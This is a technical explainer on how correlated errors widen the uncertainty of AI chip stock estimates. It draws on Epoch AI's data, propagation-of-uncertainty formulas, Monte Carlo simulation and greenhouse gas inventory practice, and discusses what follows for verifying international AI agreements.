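# Correlated Errors in Estimates of AI Chip Stocks

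## What a chip stock estimate is and what its margin of error means

An AI chip stock is the number of AI chips, or their total computing capacity, that a country, a company or the world holds on a given date. AI chips are processors that do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Chip designers rarely disclose how many they sell, so researchers estimate the number from revenue, chip prices and the output of component suppliers, and give a margin of error.

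Those inputs often go back to the same company statements and analyst reports. If one report overstates the average chip price, every count that relies on it will be too low, and adding or averaging the counts will not cancel the errors. A margin of error calculated as if the inputs were independent is then too narrow, sometimes by a large factor.

### From shipments to a stock

An estimate can count a chip when the seller ships it and books the revenue, when the customer takes delivery, or when technicians install it in a data centre. After some years the chip fails or its owner retires it. The main public source is *AI Chip Sales*, an open database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI tries to count chips at delivery, when they are ready for installation but not necessarily running.

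The number of chips installed can be well below the number delivered. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows for a lag of several months between Nvidia's recognised sales and deployment when calculating OpenAI's holdings. Epoch AI estimates that the world's computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a count that trails by three months would be about a quarter lower.

Shipments are a flow and the stock is what accumulates from them:

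stock at the end of a quarter = stock at the end of the previous quarter + shipments in the quarter − chips that failed or went out of service

Epoch AI leaves out the last term. It estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts three to six years and argues that growth has been so fast that retirements hardly affect the total. This argument holds better for computing capacity than for the number of chips. In Epoch AI's quarterly table of January 2026, chips from 2022 and 2023 make up about 9% of the capacity but about 15% of the units, so the omission matters more to anyone who wants to limit the number of chips.

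Chips differ enormously in computing capacity, so estimates need a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's capacity as a multiple of one Nvidia H100's. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. By this measure, a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, counts as roughly 2.5 H100s, and an H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules on China, counts as 0.15. The ratio is based on the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

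Epoch AI makes smaller approximations too. Nvidia's fiscal quarters do not match calendar quarters, so it assumes a constant rate of sales within each period and reassigns the chips accordingly. It also leaves out gaming GPUs, which some AI practitioners use.

### The supply chain and the three routes

Most AI chips are made in the same way. A company such as Nvidia or Google designs the chip, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates its logic circuits on silicon wafers, which are cut into individual dies. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked and sits beside the processor. TSMC then joins processor and memory in one package, mainly by a process it calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Nvidia, or a firm such as Dell or Supermicro, builds the packages into servers. Each stage leaves some commercial trace, and researchers use three of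 these traces.

A revenue-based estimate divides a seller's AI chip revenue by an estimated average price. Nvidia reported $111.0 billion of "compute" revenue for the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using Nvidia's comments on its earnings, and divides each part by a price range, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, the common server version of the B200. The revenue total is firm, but the split between models and the prices are much less certain because Nvidia does not consistently publish either.

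A packaging-based estimate starts from the capacity for joining processors to memory, mainly TSMC's CoWoS lines. The researcher estimates how many CoWoS wafers TSMC processes, what share goes to AI chips or to one designer, how many packages fit on a wafer and what fraction of them work. Multiplying these gives the estimated number of chips. The method does not require a selling price, but researchers usually depend on industry analysts for how capacity is divided between customers.

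A memory-based estimate starts from the supply of HBM. If the supply is known in gigabytes, dividing it by the memory per chip gives the number of chips. Often it is known only in dollars and must first be divided by the price per gigabyte. Epoch AI puts that price at $10 to $20, and an H200 has 141 GB. A billion dollars of HBM would therefore equip about 710,000 H200s at the low price and 355,000 at the high one, so the price range alone makes the estimate uncertain by a factor of two.

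Researchers can also run the packaging and memory routes backwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the wafers, packaging and memory used to make a given number of finished chips. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* recommends checking the chip counts by comparing these estimates with analysts' estimates of supply. The strength of this check depends on whether those analysts used different evidence, and the routes overlap more than their names suggest.

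### Independent and common errors

Suppose two people weigh the same sack of flour on the same scale. Each person misreads the needle slightly, and the scale itself reads too heavy or too light by an unknown amount. The misreadings are independent errors, because knowing one person's misreading would not help you predict the other's. The scale's error is a common error, which both weighings share because they use the same scale.

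The standard deviation measures the typical size of an error. It is the square root of the average squared deviation from the mean. If the reading slips have a standard deviation of 1 kg and the faults in scales of this make have a standard deviation of 2 kg, the squares add to 1 + 4 = 5, so one person's total error has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2 kg. A 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an estimate and should contain the true value nine times in ten. If the errors follow a bell curve, the interval extends 1.64 standard deviations to either side, which is about 3.7 kg here.

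Correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that measures how strongly two errors tend to move together. At 0 they show no such tendency, and at 1 they rise and fall in exact proportion. Covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations. In the example, the two people share only the error from the faulty scale, so their covariance is the square of that error's standard deviation, which is 4. Dividing by the product of the two people's standard deviations, 5, gives a correlation of 0.8.

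If a hundred people weigh the sack on this scale and we average their readings, their errors in reading the needle largely cancel. The scale's own error does not cancel, because it is the same in every weighing, so the standard deviation of the average is still about 2 kg. Anyone who treated the weighings as independent would quote 0.22 kg, which is nine times too small. Worse, the readings would cluster tightly, and this agreement would look like confirmation of the weight, although it would only show that people read the needle consistently.

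A shared price assumption can push several chip counts off in the same direction. Epoch AI uses a single price range, $25,000 to $32,000, for the H100 and H200 together throughout 2024. If the true average was close to $25,000, the counts for all four quarters are too low, and adding them up doesn't cancel the error.

### The world stock and its interval

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the 18 November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the capacity. The total in H100-equivalents varies by edition. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave more than 15 million at the first release. The medians in the January 2026 table, which covers only part of the last quarter of 2025, add up to about 18 million, and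 a later Epoch AI estimate of chip smuggling implies about 22 million at the end of 2025.

The stock has grown a good deal since. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A projection from the 22 million has the world total roughly doubling by then.

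Epoch AI says that most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, or roughly 1.5 times in either direction from the median. Each interval covers a single entry, usually one chip model in one quarter, and the widths vary. For Nvidia's B300 in the third quarter of 2025, the interval is 461,000 to 638,000 units, a factor of 1.4, while for Google's TPU v7 in the same quarter it is 24,000 to 78,000, a factor of more than three. Epoch AI describes its intervals for Huawei's chips as "relatively unprincipled", and the January table has none for Amazon's.

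An interval for the total requires a further assumption about how the errors in the entries are correlated. In the January table, the medians without Amazon add up to 16.2 million H100-equivalents. If the errors were perfectly correlated, every entry would be at its low end or its high end at the same time, and the 90% interval for the total would be 13.1 to 19.9 million. If the errors were independent, most would cancel, and the usual approximation would give an interval of 15.6 to 16.8 million.

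| Assumption about the errors | 90% interval, million H100-equivalents | Width |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 15.6 to 16.8 | 1.1 |
| All common | 13.1 to 19.9 | 6.7 |

Both rows use the same entries with the same individual intervals, so the sixfold difference in width comes entirely from the assumption about correlation. Neither extreme is realistic, because Nvidia's entries share revenue figures and price ranges, whereas an error in the price of a TPU does not necessarily imply an error in the price of a B300. The defensible interval lies somewhere in between, and finding it requires knowing what the entries share.

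### Chip counts in agreements on AI

Forecasters use chip stock estimates to judge how fast AI can progress. The estimates also matter for trade policy. US licensing rules for the H200 require applicants to show that exports to China will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers, and regulators cannot assess this without some estimate of how much capacity there is.

The most demanding use of a chip stock estimate is in verifying an international agreement that limits chips or computing capacity. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) considers a treaty that requires states to report the existence, location and identifiers of their cutting-edge AI chips. A main violation to detect would be having many chips at undeclared sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025)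 describes a central registry that owners must update with every sale. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes inspections of declared data centres, which have a precedent in the inspections that count reentry vehicles on deployed missiles. These registries and inspections cover only the chips a party declares. To judge whether the party has more, a verifier can compare its declarations with an outside estimate of its total stock.

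*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) makes this comparison for the whole world. Of 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI's data trace 15.7 million to an owner, which leaves 4.5 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They take this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

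The 20.2 million figure has no stated margin of error, and the bound is sensitive to it. If actual production was 10% higher and the traced number is right, the remainder is 6.5 million instead of 4.5 million. The shared origin of the two figures helps somewhat, because errors that would add up in a sum can partly cancel in a subtraction. An error that inflates both figures by 10% changes their difference by only 10%. Even so, a million chips is just 5% of the total, which is less than the uncertainty Epoch AI reports for almost any single entry.

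The quantities that matter to an agreement can be far smaller. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, covers any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The upper figure is about half a percent of the world stock at the end of 2025. No estimate of the world stock could reveal a facility of that size, so such estimates should be used to put an upper bound on the size of a hidden stock.

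The width of an estimate's interval can change what readers conclude from it. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's computing capacity at the median and most of it at the upper end. A narrow interval around the median would have left out the possibility that most of China's capacity was smuggled.

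Suppose a party to an agreement declares 2 million H100-equivalents, and outside analysts combine several estimates to get 2.3 million, with a 90% interval of 2.15 to 2.45 million. The declaration falls outside the interval, so the other parties may allege that 300,000 are missing. If the analysts overlooked a common error and the interval should have been 1.7 to 2.9 million, the declaration is compatible with the evidence and the accusation has no basis. The same mistake can also protect a violator. If the analysts had estimated exactly 2 million, give or take 150,000, they would have seemed to rule out a hidden stock of 300,000, enough for three of the 100,000-chip facilities above, when the correct interval would have easily allowed for it. Both cases assume honest data, and a party that controls the figures could shift several estimates at once.

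## Carrying errors through a chip model by formula

The 90% interval for the world total was six times wider with fully common errors than with independent ones. The law of propagation of uncertainty is a single formula that covers both cases and every degree of correlation between them. The standard reference for it is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, published by JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international measurement and standards bodies.

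### The general law

Suppose a result y depends on several inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, as a chip count depends on revenue and price. The law is:

u²(y) = Σᵢ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here u(xᵢ) is the standard deviation of the error in input xᵢ, and u(y) is that of the error in the result y. The sensitivity coefficient cᵢ is the partial derivative of y with respect to xᵢ, which is how much y changes per unit of a small change in xᵢ while the other inputs stay fixed. The correlation between the errors in xᵢ and xⱼ is r(xᵢ, xⱼ), so u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ) r(xᵢ, xⱼ) is their covariance. The left sum runs over all inputs, and the right sum runs over all pairs of inputs, counting each pair once.

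If the errors are independent, the sum over pairs is zero, and each input contributes the square of the error it causes in the result. If they are correlated, the sum can be positive or negative. Positively correlated errors in two inputs widen the result's interval if increasing either input moves the result in the same direction, and narrow it if one raises the result and the other lowers it. Four inputs have 6 pairs and twenty have 190, so modest correlations can have a large effect in a model with many inputs.

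The law requires standard deviations, but chip researchers usually publish 90% intervals. For a bell curve, JCGM divides half the interval's width by 1.64 to get the standard deviation. Epoch AI's 2024 price range for the H100 and H200, $25,000 to $32,000, has a half-width of $3,500, so the standard deviation is about $2,100, or 7.5% of the midpoint. If the price had to fall within the range and every price in it were equally likely, JCGM would divide by √3 instead and get about $2,000, which is nearly the same.

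### Revenue, share and price

A revenue-based estimate for one chip model has the form

N = R × s / P

where N is the number of chips, R the seller's AI chip revenue, s the model's share of that revenue and P its average price. With $30 billion of revenue, a share of 80% and a price of $30,000, N is 800,000.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum: ln N = ln R + ln s − ln P. A small change in the logarithm of a number is approximately the relative change in the number itself, so small relative errors combine in the same way:

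ΔN/N ≈ ΔR/R + Δs/s − ΔP/P

Write v for a relative standard deviation, so that v(P) = u(P)/P. Squaring both sides and averaging over the possible errors gives:

v²(N) = v²(R) + v²(s) + v²(P) + 2 r(R,s) v(R) v(s) − 2 r(R,P) v(R) v(P) − 2 r(s,P) v(s) v(P)

The covariance terms that involve price have a minus sign because price is in the denominator. A positive correlation between share and price therefore makes the count more precise.

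If the revenue is known almost exactly and the relative standard deviations are 10% for the share and 15% for the price, the equation reduces to v²(N) = 0.0325 − 0.03 r, where r is the correlation between the share and price errors.

| Correlation of share and price errors | Relative standard deviation | 90% interval for the 800,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| +0.6 | 12% | 640,000 to 960,000 |
| 0 | 18% | 560,000 to 1,040,000 |
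| −0.6 | 22.5% | 500,000 to 1,100,000 |

A researcher who ignores the correlation gets the interval in the middle row. It is one and a half times as wide as it should be if the true correlation is +0.6, and a fifth too narrow if the true correlation is −0.6.

The errors in price and revenue share could plausibly be correlated positively or negatively. An analyst may have calculated the revenue share by multiplying a unit count by an assumed price. If that price is 10% too high, the share is 10% too high too, and a researcher who divides by the same price recovers the analyst's unit count, so the price error cancels. But an analyst who wrongly believes that the seller cut prices to win orders will set the price too low and the share too high, and both mistakes inflate the count.

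Splitting revenue among chip models also correlates the errors in their counts, because the shares must add up to 100%. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may have misallocated revenue between Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations. Suppose $30 billion is split equally between Hopper chips at $25,000 and Blackwell chips at $37,500, which gives 600,000 and 400,000 chips. If $3 billion assigned to one generation belongs to the other, the Hopper count is off by 120,000 and the Blackwell count by 80,000 in the opposite direction, so the total is off by only 40,000. Combining the two errors as if they were independent would give 144,000, more than three times the actual error.

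Price estimates can be correlated too. Epoch AI estimates the price of the GB300, the server version of Nvidia's B300, by applying a premium of 10–20% to its GB200 range. It assumes the premium and the GB200 price are uncorrelated and gets a range of $38,000 to $49,000. This assumption matters little, since even perfect correlation would only widen the range to about $36,000 to $50,000. But the calculation gives the GB200 and GB300 prices a correlation of about 0.94, because nearly all the uncertainty in the GB300 price comes from the GB200 price. Anyone who uses the two ranges as separate inputs and adds up the chips has to include that correlation.

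### Adding up quarters

A stock estimate adds many quarters of shipments. Suppose a company ships 500,000 chips in each of eight quarters, and each quarterly figure has a standard deviation of 20%, or 100,000 chips. If every pair of quarters has the same correlation r, the law for n quarters becomes

u(total) = u(one quarter) × √(n + n(n − 1) r)

For eight quarters, the square root is √8, or about 2.8, if the errors are independent. It is √36, or 6, if their correlation is 0.5, and √64, or 8, if all the quarters share the same price error.

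| Correlation between quarters | Standard deviation of the total | 90% interval for the 4.0 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280,000 (7%) | 3.5 to 4.5 million |
| 0.5 | 600,000 (15%) | 3.0 to 5.0 million |
| 1 | 800,000 (20%) | 2.7 to 5.3 million |

JCGM gives an electrical example of the bottom row. A technician calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard resistor, whose value has a standard deviation of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. The total resistance has a standard deviation of 1 ohm, because any error in the standard's value carries over to all ten resistors. The formula for independent errors would give 0.32 ohm, which JCGM calls incorrect.

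Dividing the standard deviation by the total shows why adding quarters stops helping:

relative error of the total = relative error of one quarter × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

The term containing n shrinks as the number of quarters grows, but r stays constant. At a correlation of 0.5, the relative error falls from 20% for one quarter to 15% for eight and 14.3% for forty, and it can't fall below 14.1% however many quarters are added. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 3.2% after forty quarters.

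It is often hard to say whether a correlation is 0.3 or 0.6. JCGM points out that an analyst can avoid the question by making the shared influence a separate input. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 is equivalent to giving each quarter a common error of 14.1% and a separate error of 14.1%, which combine to 20%. Over eight quarters, the common error adds up to 566,000 chips and the separate errors to 200,000, which combine to the same 600,000 as before. The analyst then has to estimate how wrong the shared assumption could be, which is usually easier than guessing a correlation.

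Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, so its compute revenue includes other server components, which raises the revenue per chip. Epoch AI estimates from a 2023 article that these components made up less than 10% of data centre revenue, and it allows for them by widening its price ranges and raising some of them. If that allowance is too small, it is probably too small for several chip models and years at once. Writing the count as N = R × s / (P × (1 + m)), where m is the average server premium per chip, would put this shared error in m and leave the errors in the chip prices closer to independent.

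An error in the failure rate, like an error in a shared price, pushes the estimate for every batch in the same direction. Suppose a company shipped a million chips a year for three years, and the batches are now one, two and three years old. If an estimated 6% of surviving chips fail each year, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about 2.65 million chips remain. The errors in the three batches add up to a standard deviation of about 166,000 chips. Treating them as independent would give only 102,000. The oldest batch contributes the most because the rate has been applied to it three times.

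### How greenhouse gas inventories treat the same problem

Governments do a similar calculation to report their greenhouse gas emissions. They multiply activity data, such as the tonnes of coal burned, by an emission factor, such as the carbon dioxide released per tonne, and add up the results. Guidelines from the UN's climate science panel (IPCC, 2006) offer two ways to combine the errors: Approach 1 uses the propagation formula, and Approach 2 uses simulation. *Uncertainties* (Paciornik, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) updated the relevant chapter of the guidelines.

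By default, Approach 1 treats errors in emission factors as fully correlated between years and errors in activity data as independent. Inventory compilers often use the same emission factor every year, so an error in it recurs, but they collect new activity data each time. In a chip model, a price range that a researcher reuses for several quarters is like the emission factor, and the seller's quarterly revenue is like the activity data.

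The defaults are flexible. If a compiler knows only the overall uncertainty of a category, Paciornik and colleagues suggest assuming correlation when some of the parameters are the same in both years or come from the same source. They also warn that a census can have small random errors but a large bias, which will probably be about the same every year because the same people collect the data in the same way. Similarly, Nvidia's reported total revenue is reliable, but if it includes a steady amount from software or server components that a researcher has overlooked, the chip count will be too high every quarter.

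Inventories also show that a correlation that makes a total more uncertain can make a trend less uncertain. Suppose a company's estimated sales double from 500,000 chips in one year to a million in the next, and each figure has a standard deviation of 20%. If all the error comes from one price assumption, both figures are off by the same percentage and the estimated growth of 100% is exactly right. If the errors are independent, the growth has a standard deviation of 57 percentage points.

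The IPCC's worksheet separates these cases with two sensitivities. Type A is the change in the trend, in percentage points, when a category's emissions rise by 1% in both years, and Type B is the change when they rise by 1% in the current year only. In the chip example, Type A is 0 and Type B is 2. Multiplying Type B by the 20% error, and by √2 because independent errors can occur in both years, gives the 57 points. A researcher who has the price badly wrong may therefore still estimate sales growth quite well, provided the price error stays the same. Epoch AI sets a new price range for most years, and neighbouring ranges overlap, so the price errors are partly correlated from year to year.

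Approach 1 allows only full correlation or independence, and Paciornik and colleagues recommend Approach 2 where partial correlations are relevant. For fully correlated categories, they recommend adding them together first and assigning one uncertainty to the sum.

Inputs that share a data source do not always need to be treated as dependent. The IPCC cites Zhao and Frey (2004), who found in case studies of toxic air pollutants that treating emission factors from the same data source as dependent or independent did not matter to the overall uncertainty, but it cautions that this result is specific to those case studies. Its general advice is that a dependency matters only if it is strong and the result is sensitive to both inputs. Price assumptions in a revenue-based chip model often meet both conditions.

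The IPCC considers the formula adequate when the standard deviation is below 30% of the mean, the errors are roughly symmetric, and the compiler has dealt explicitly with any significant correlations. It adds that the results are still informative if these conditions are not strictly met. Its own comparisons, which use 95% intervals, partly support this. For Finland's emissions in 2003, the formula gave ±16% and simulation gave −14% to +15%. For the United Kingdom, the formula gave ±17% and simulation gave −6% to +17%, so the formula matched the upper end but put the lower end much too low.

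Paciornik and colleagues also apply the 30% limit to half the width of the 95% interval, which is about twice as strict as applying it to the standard deviation. A chip estimate whose 90% interval spans a factor of two has a relative standard deviation of about 21%, so it passes the looser test and fails the stricter one. The estimate for Google's TPU v7 has a much wider interval and fails both.

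### Where the formula fails

The law approximates the relationship between inputs and result with a straight line, which is accurate only for small errors. When the relationship is strongly curved, JCGM requires extra terms in the formula. The IPCC notes that without corrections the formula tends to understate the uncertainty of products and quotients with large errors.

Division by an uncertain price is the most common case in chip models. Suppose a chip brings in $24 billion in revenue and its price is $30,000, with a symmetric 90% interval of $20,000 to $40,000. The formula gives 800,000 chips, with an interval of about 530,000 to 1.07 million. But $24 billion buys 600,000 chips at the high price and 1.2 million at the low one, so the correct interval is 600,000 to 1.2 million. The average of the possible counts is also about 4% higher than 800,000, because a price below $30,000 adds more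 chips than a price equally far above it removes. The formula underestimates this average in every quarter, so adding quarters together does not remove the bias.

IPCC says its multiplication rule is "not applicable to division", whereas JCGM's version allows negative powers and hence division. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the derivation holds for a quotient as long as the errors are small. But the result quickly becomes lopsided as the errors grow. Even with the 15% price error in the earlier example, price alone could make the count 33% higher or 20% lower, where the formula would give 25% in either direction.

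Working in logarithms solves much of this problem. JCGM notes that taking the logarithm turns a product or quotient into an exact sum. If the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the researcher can calculate the interval on that scale and convert it back. For the 800,000 chips with an 18% error, this gives 590,000 to 1.08 million instead of 560,000 to 1.04 million, and the lower end can never fall below zero. The method does not extend to sums, so it works for one chip model in one quarter but not for a stock.

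Skewed ranges cause problems even without division. The IPCC gives the example of a range from 65% below the mean to 126% above it, which the formula might represent as plus or minus 100%. The lower end would then be zero, which is far too low, and the upper end would also be too low. Paciornik and colleagues tell compilers who use the formula with a skewed range to apply the larger of its two sides in both directions. This is cautious, but it extends the shorter side to values that nobody considers likely.

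The formula cannot account for hard limits. Suppose the packaging lines available to a designer can handle at most 900,000 chips a quarter, while the revenue-based estimate is 800,000 with a standard deviation of 18%. On a bell curve, about a quarter of the probability lies above that limit. Finland's inventory has a similar limit at zero, since some very uncertain sources cannot have negative emissions, and IPCC notes that simulation can use this knowledge but the formula cannot. Cutting off the impossible values is not a good remedy, because it shifts the mean and spread of what remains. For a limit at zero, IPCC recommends choosing a distribution that excludes negative values from the start.

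## Simulating chip stocks when the inputs move together

A Monte Carlo simulation avoids most of the formula's weaknesses. The researcher draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the chip count, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results gives the uncertainty, and division, skewed ranges and hard limits need little special treatment. The standard reference is JCGM's *Propagation of Distributions Using a Monte Carlo Method* (2008), a supplement to its guide. JCGM tells researchers to assign a joint distribution to inputs that are not independent. Simulation software usually samples each input separately unless the user specifies otherwise, so researchers can easily assume independence without meaning to.

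### Epoch AI's Nvidia model step by step

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data describes such a model for Nvidia. Take the H100 and H200, which Epoch AI treats as one product, in an average quarter of Nvidia's fiscal year 2025. Compute revenue for the year was $102.3 billion, or about $25.6 billion a quarter. One draw then works roughly as follows:

1. Multiply the revenue by the share that came from hardware, which Epoch AI puts at 95–99%.
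2. Multiply the result by the share that came from the H100 and H200, which was around 80% at the time.
3. Draw an average price and divide by it.

Epoch AI models its 2024 price range of $25,000 to $32,000 as log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve. If the two ends are the 5th and 95th percentiles, the range translates into:

median = √(25,000 × 32,000) ≈ $28,300

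σ = ln(32,000 / 25,000) / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.075

price in one draw = 28,300 × e^(0.075 z)

Here σ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale, and z is a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dividing by such a price gives the count the correct lopsided interval. Three draws might look like this:

| Hardware share | H100/H200 share | z | Price | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
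| 97% | 80% | 0.8 | $30,000 | 662,000 |
| 96% | 77% | −0.9 | $26,400 | 717,000 |
| 98% | 83% | 0.1 | $28,500 | 731,000 |

The researcher adds up all quarters and chip models within each draw to get a stock, then sorts the totals. With 10,000 draws, the 500th and 9,500th totals are the ends of the 90% interval.

According to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components, that model uses 10,000 draws. JCGM suggests that a million is often enough, but the difference hardly matters here. With 10,000 draws, random sampling would typically shift either end of a quarterly H100/H200 interval by about 0.2% of the count, while the interval extends some 15% or more in each direction. More draws also would not correct a wrong assumption about correlation.

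The exact shape of the price distribution matters little too. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, its AMD model used to draw prices from a uniform distribution and its TPU model from a normal one. Epoch AI switched both to log-normal in January 2026, and the medians and intervals barely changed.

A simulation covers only the uncertainties the researcher enters. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip ownership data estimates that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, added between 237,000 and 258,000 GPUs in 2025, a range of only about 4% in either direction. The simulation varies Nvidia's chip counts, the delay before installation and the power drawn by Blackwell servers, but treats the power capacity CoreWeave reported as exact. If CoreWeave measures capacity differently from how Epoch AI assumes, every draw is wrong by a similar proportion.

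Coding errors also affect every draw. Epoch AI found that its Nvidia code used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which lowered the counts for both years. The published intervals did not account for this error. Fixing it put the H100/H200 count above Nvidia's own figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly and ended up with almost the same total.

### The choices that set the correlation

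A modeller can draw one price and use it for all four quarters of 2024, or draw a new price from the same range for each quarter. Both methods give the same interval for any single quarter, but considerably different intervals for the annual total. The medians in Epoch AI's January 2026 table add up to 2.67 million H100s and H200s for 2024. The quarterly intervals imply a standard deviation of about 9.8%, and the price range alone would give 7.5%. If the quarters share only the price, the correlation between any two of them is about 7.5² / 9.8², or 0.6.

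| How the simulation draws its inputs | Correlation between quarters | 90% interval for 2024, millions |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs separately each quarter | 0 | 2.47 to 2.91 |
| One price for the year, the rest separately | 0.6 | 2.34 to 3.06 |
| All inputs once for the year | 1 | 2.28 to 3.14 |

Epoch AI does not explain in its written methodology which of these the Nvidia model does. It publishes the code in a repository named ai-chip-counts and refers readers there for most of the detail on uncertainty in the ownership estimates built on that model. The written description can also be out of date. It still describes AMD's prices as uniformly distributed, although the changelog records the switch to a log-normal distribution.

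Drawing the inputs once a year seems more realistic than drawing them every quarter, because a mistake about the average price or the allowance for server revenue would probably last longer than a quarter. Even separate draws for each year would be too independent, because Epoch AI raised both its 2024 and 2025 ranges to account for possible server revenue and a sales figure from Nvidia's chief executive. Fitting prices to a known total pushes errors in different years in opposite directions, since overcounting one year then requires undercounting another.

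Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip components data estimates TSMC's 3-nanometre wafer output by dividing revenue from that process by a fixed $20,000 per wafer. The resulting counts are higher than those of the research firm SemiAnalysis in all four quarters compared, by 13%, 6%, 11% and 4%. Epoch AI suggests the fixed price as one possible reason. If the true price was higher than $20,000 throughout, all four counts would be too high.

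Revenue shares are negatively correlated because they must add up to 100%. In its TPU model, Epoch AI draws a share for each chip version and then rescales the shares to reach that total. The correlation between any two shares is −1 with two versions and −0.5 with three whose shares are drawn in the same way. Rescaling also changes the uncertainty the modeller entered. If two shares are drawn independently, each with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, rescaling reduces each standard deviation to about 7 points.

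Most other inputs are independent by default. Before Amazon disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI estimated the number from two large data centres. It added the chips at both sites and divided by two uncertain shares: the sites' share of the Trainium2 chips used by Anthropic, and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips.

| Input | 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Chips at New Carlisle, Indiana | 500,000 to 1 million |
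| Chips at Madison, Mississippi | 190,000 to 540,000 |
| The two sites' share of Anthropic's chips | 70% to 85% |
| Anthropic's share of all chips | 60% to 90% |
| Estimated total | 1.3 to 2.7 million |

The interval for the total spans a factor of 2.1, almost exactly what the propagation formula gives if all four inputs are independent. But Epoch AI estimated the chips at both sites partly from satellite data, so a mistake in how it infers chip counts from buildings could affect both. If the errors for the two sites were fully correlated, the interval would be about 1.2 to 3.0 million. If all four inputs were at the ends of their ranges that push the total in the same direction, it would be 0.9 to 3.7 million.

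### The GB300 price

For the GB300, Epoch AI openly assumes no correlation between the GB200 price of $33,000 to $42,000 and the premium of 10–20%. The ends of the range depend on that choice:

| Correlation of GB200 price and premium | 90% interval for the GB300 price |
|---|---|
| −1 | $39,600 to $46,200 |
| 0 | $37,600 to $48,600 |
| +1 | $36,300 to $50,400 |

The base chip price and the B300's percentage premium may be negatively correlated. Epoch AI calculates that the B300's extra memory would add about $6,000 to the price if the memory costs $15 per gigabyte and Nvidia earns its usual margin on it. A fixed $6,000 is 18% of a $33,000 chip but only 14% of a $42,000 one, so the percentage premium shrinks as the base price grows. The GB300 would then cost $39,000 to $48,000. The correlation could also be positive, for example if Epoch AI has generally overestimated what customers are willing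 to pay for Nvidia's newest products.

Elsewhere in the same methodology, Epoch AI takes the cautious approach. It estimates that a standalone B200 costs $5,700 to $7,300 to make and that Nvidia's gross margin is 75–80%. One of the price ranges it derives from these estimates, $22,800 to $36,500, combines the low cost with the low margin and the high cost with the high margin, which amounts to assuming that cost and margin are fully correlated. Drawing them independently would give a narrower range of about $24,400 to $34,100.

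### Inferring the correlation from published intervals

A reader who cannot inspect the draws can still estimate the correlation if the modeller publishes an interval for the total. Let wᵢ be the widths of the intervals for the separate entries and W the width of the interval for their sum. If every pair of entries has the same correlation r, the propagation law gives, approximately:

r = (W² − Σ wᵢ²) / ((Σ wᵢ)² − Σ wᵢ²)

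For the H100 and H200 in 2024, the quarterly interval widths add up to 861,000 chips, which is how wide the annual interval would be if the quarterly errors were fully correlated. If the errors were independent, the annual width would be 434,000, the square root of the sum of the squared quarterly widths. A published annual width of 700,000 would imply a correlation of about 0.55 between quarters.

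The January table gives no interval for the total, and readers cannot derive one from its calendar-quarter figures. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end in late January, April, July and October, so most calendar quarters combine parts of two fiscal quarters. If the errors in the two fiscal quarters were independent, the calendar quarter's relative interval would be about 25% narrower than that of either fiscal quarter. The B200 interval does not narrow in this way. It spans a factor of 1.36 both in the third quarter of 2025, which combines two fiscal quarters, and in the incomplete fourth quarter, which draws on only one.

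The widths are probably equal because Epoch AI converted the percentiles themselves from fiscal to calendar quarters. We can test this by treating the B200's 5th and 95th percentiles as constant daily rates within each fiscal quarter and working back from October 2025, which predicts the interval for the fourth quarter of 2024 to within ten chips at both ends. Percentiles add up this precisely only if the errors are fully correlated or someone added the percentiles directly. The equal widths are therefore not reliable evidence of how the underlying simulation draws its prices.

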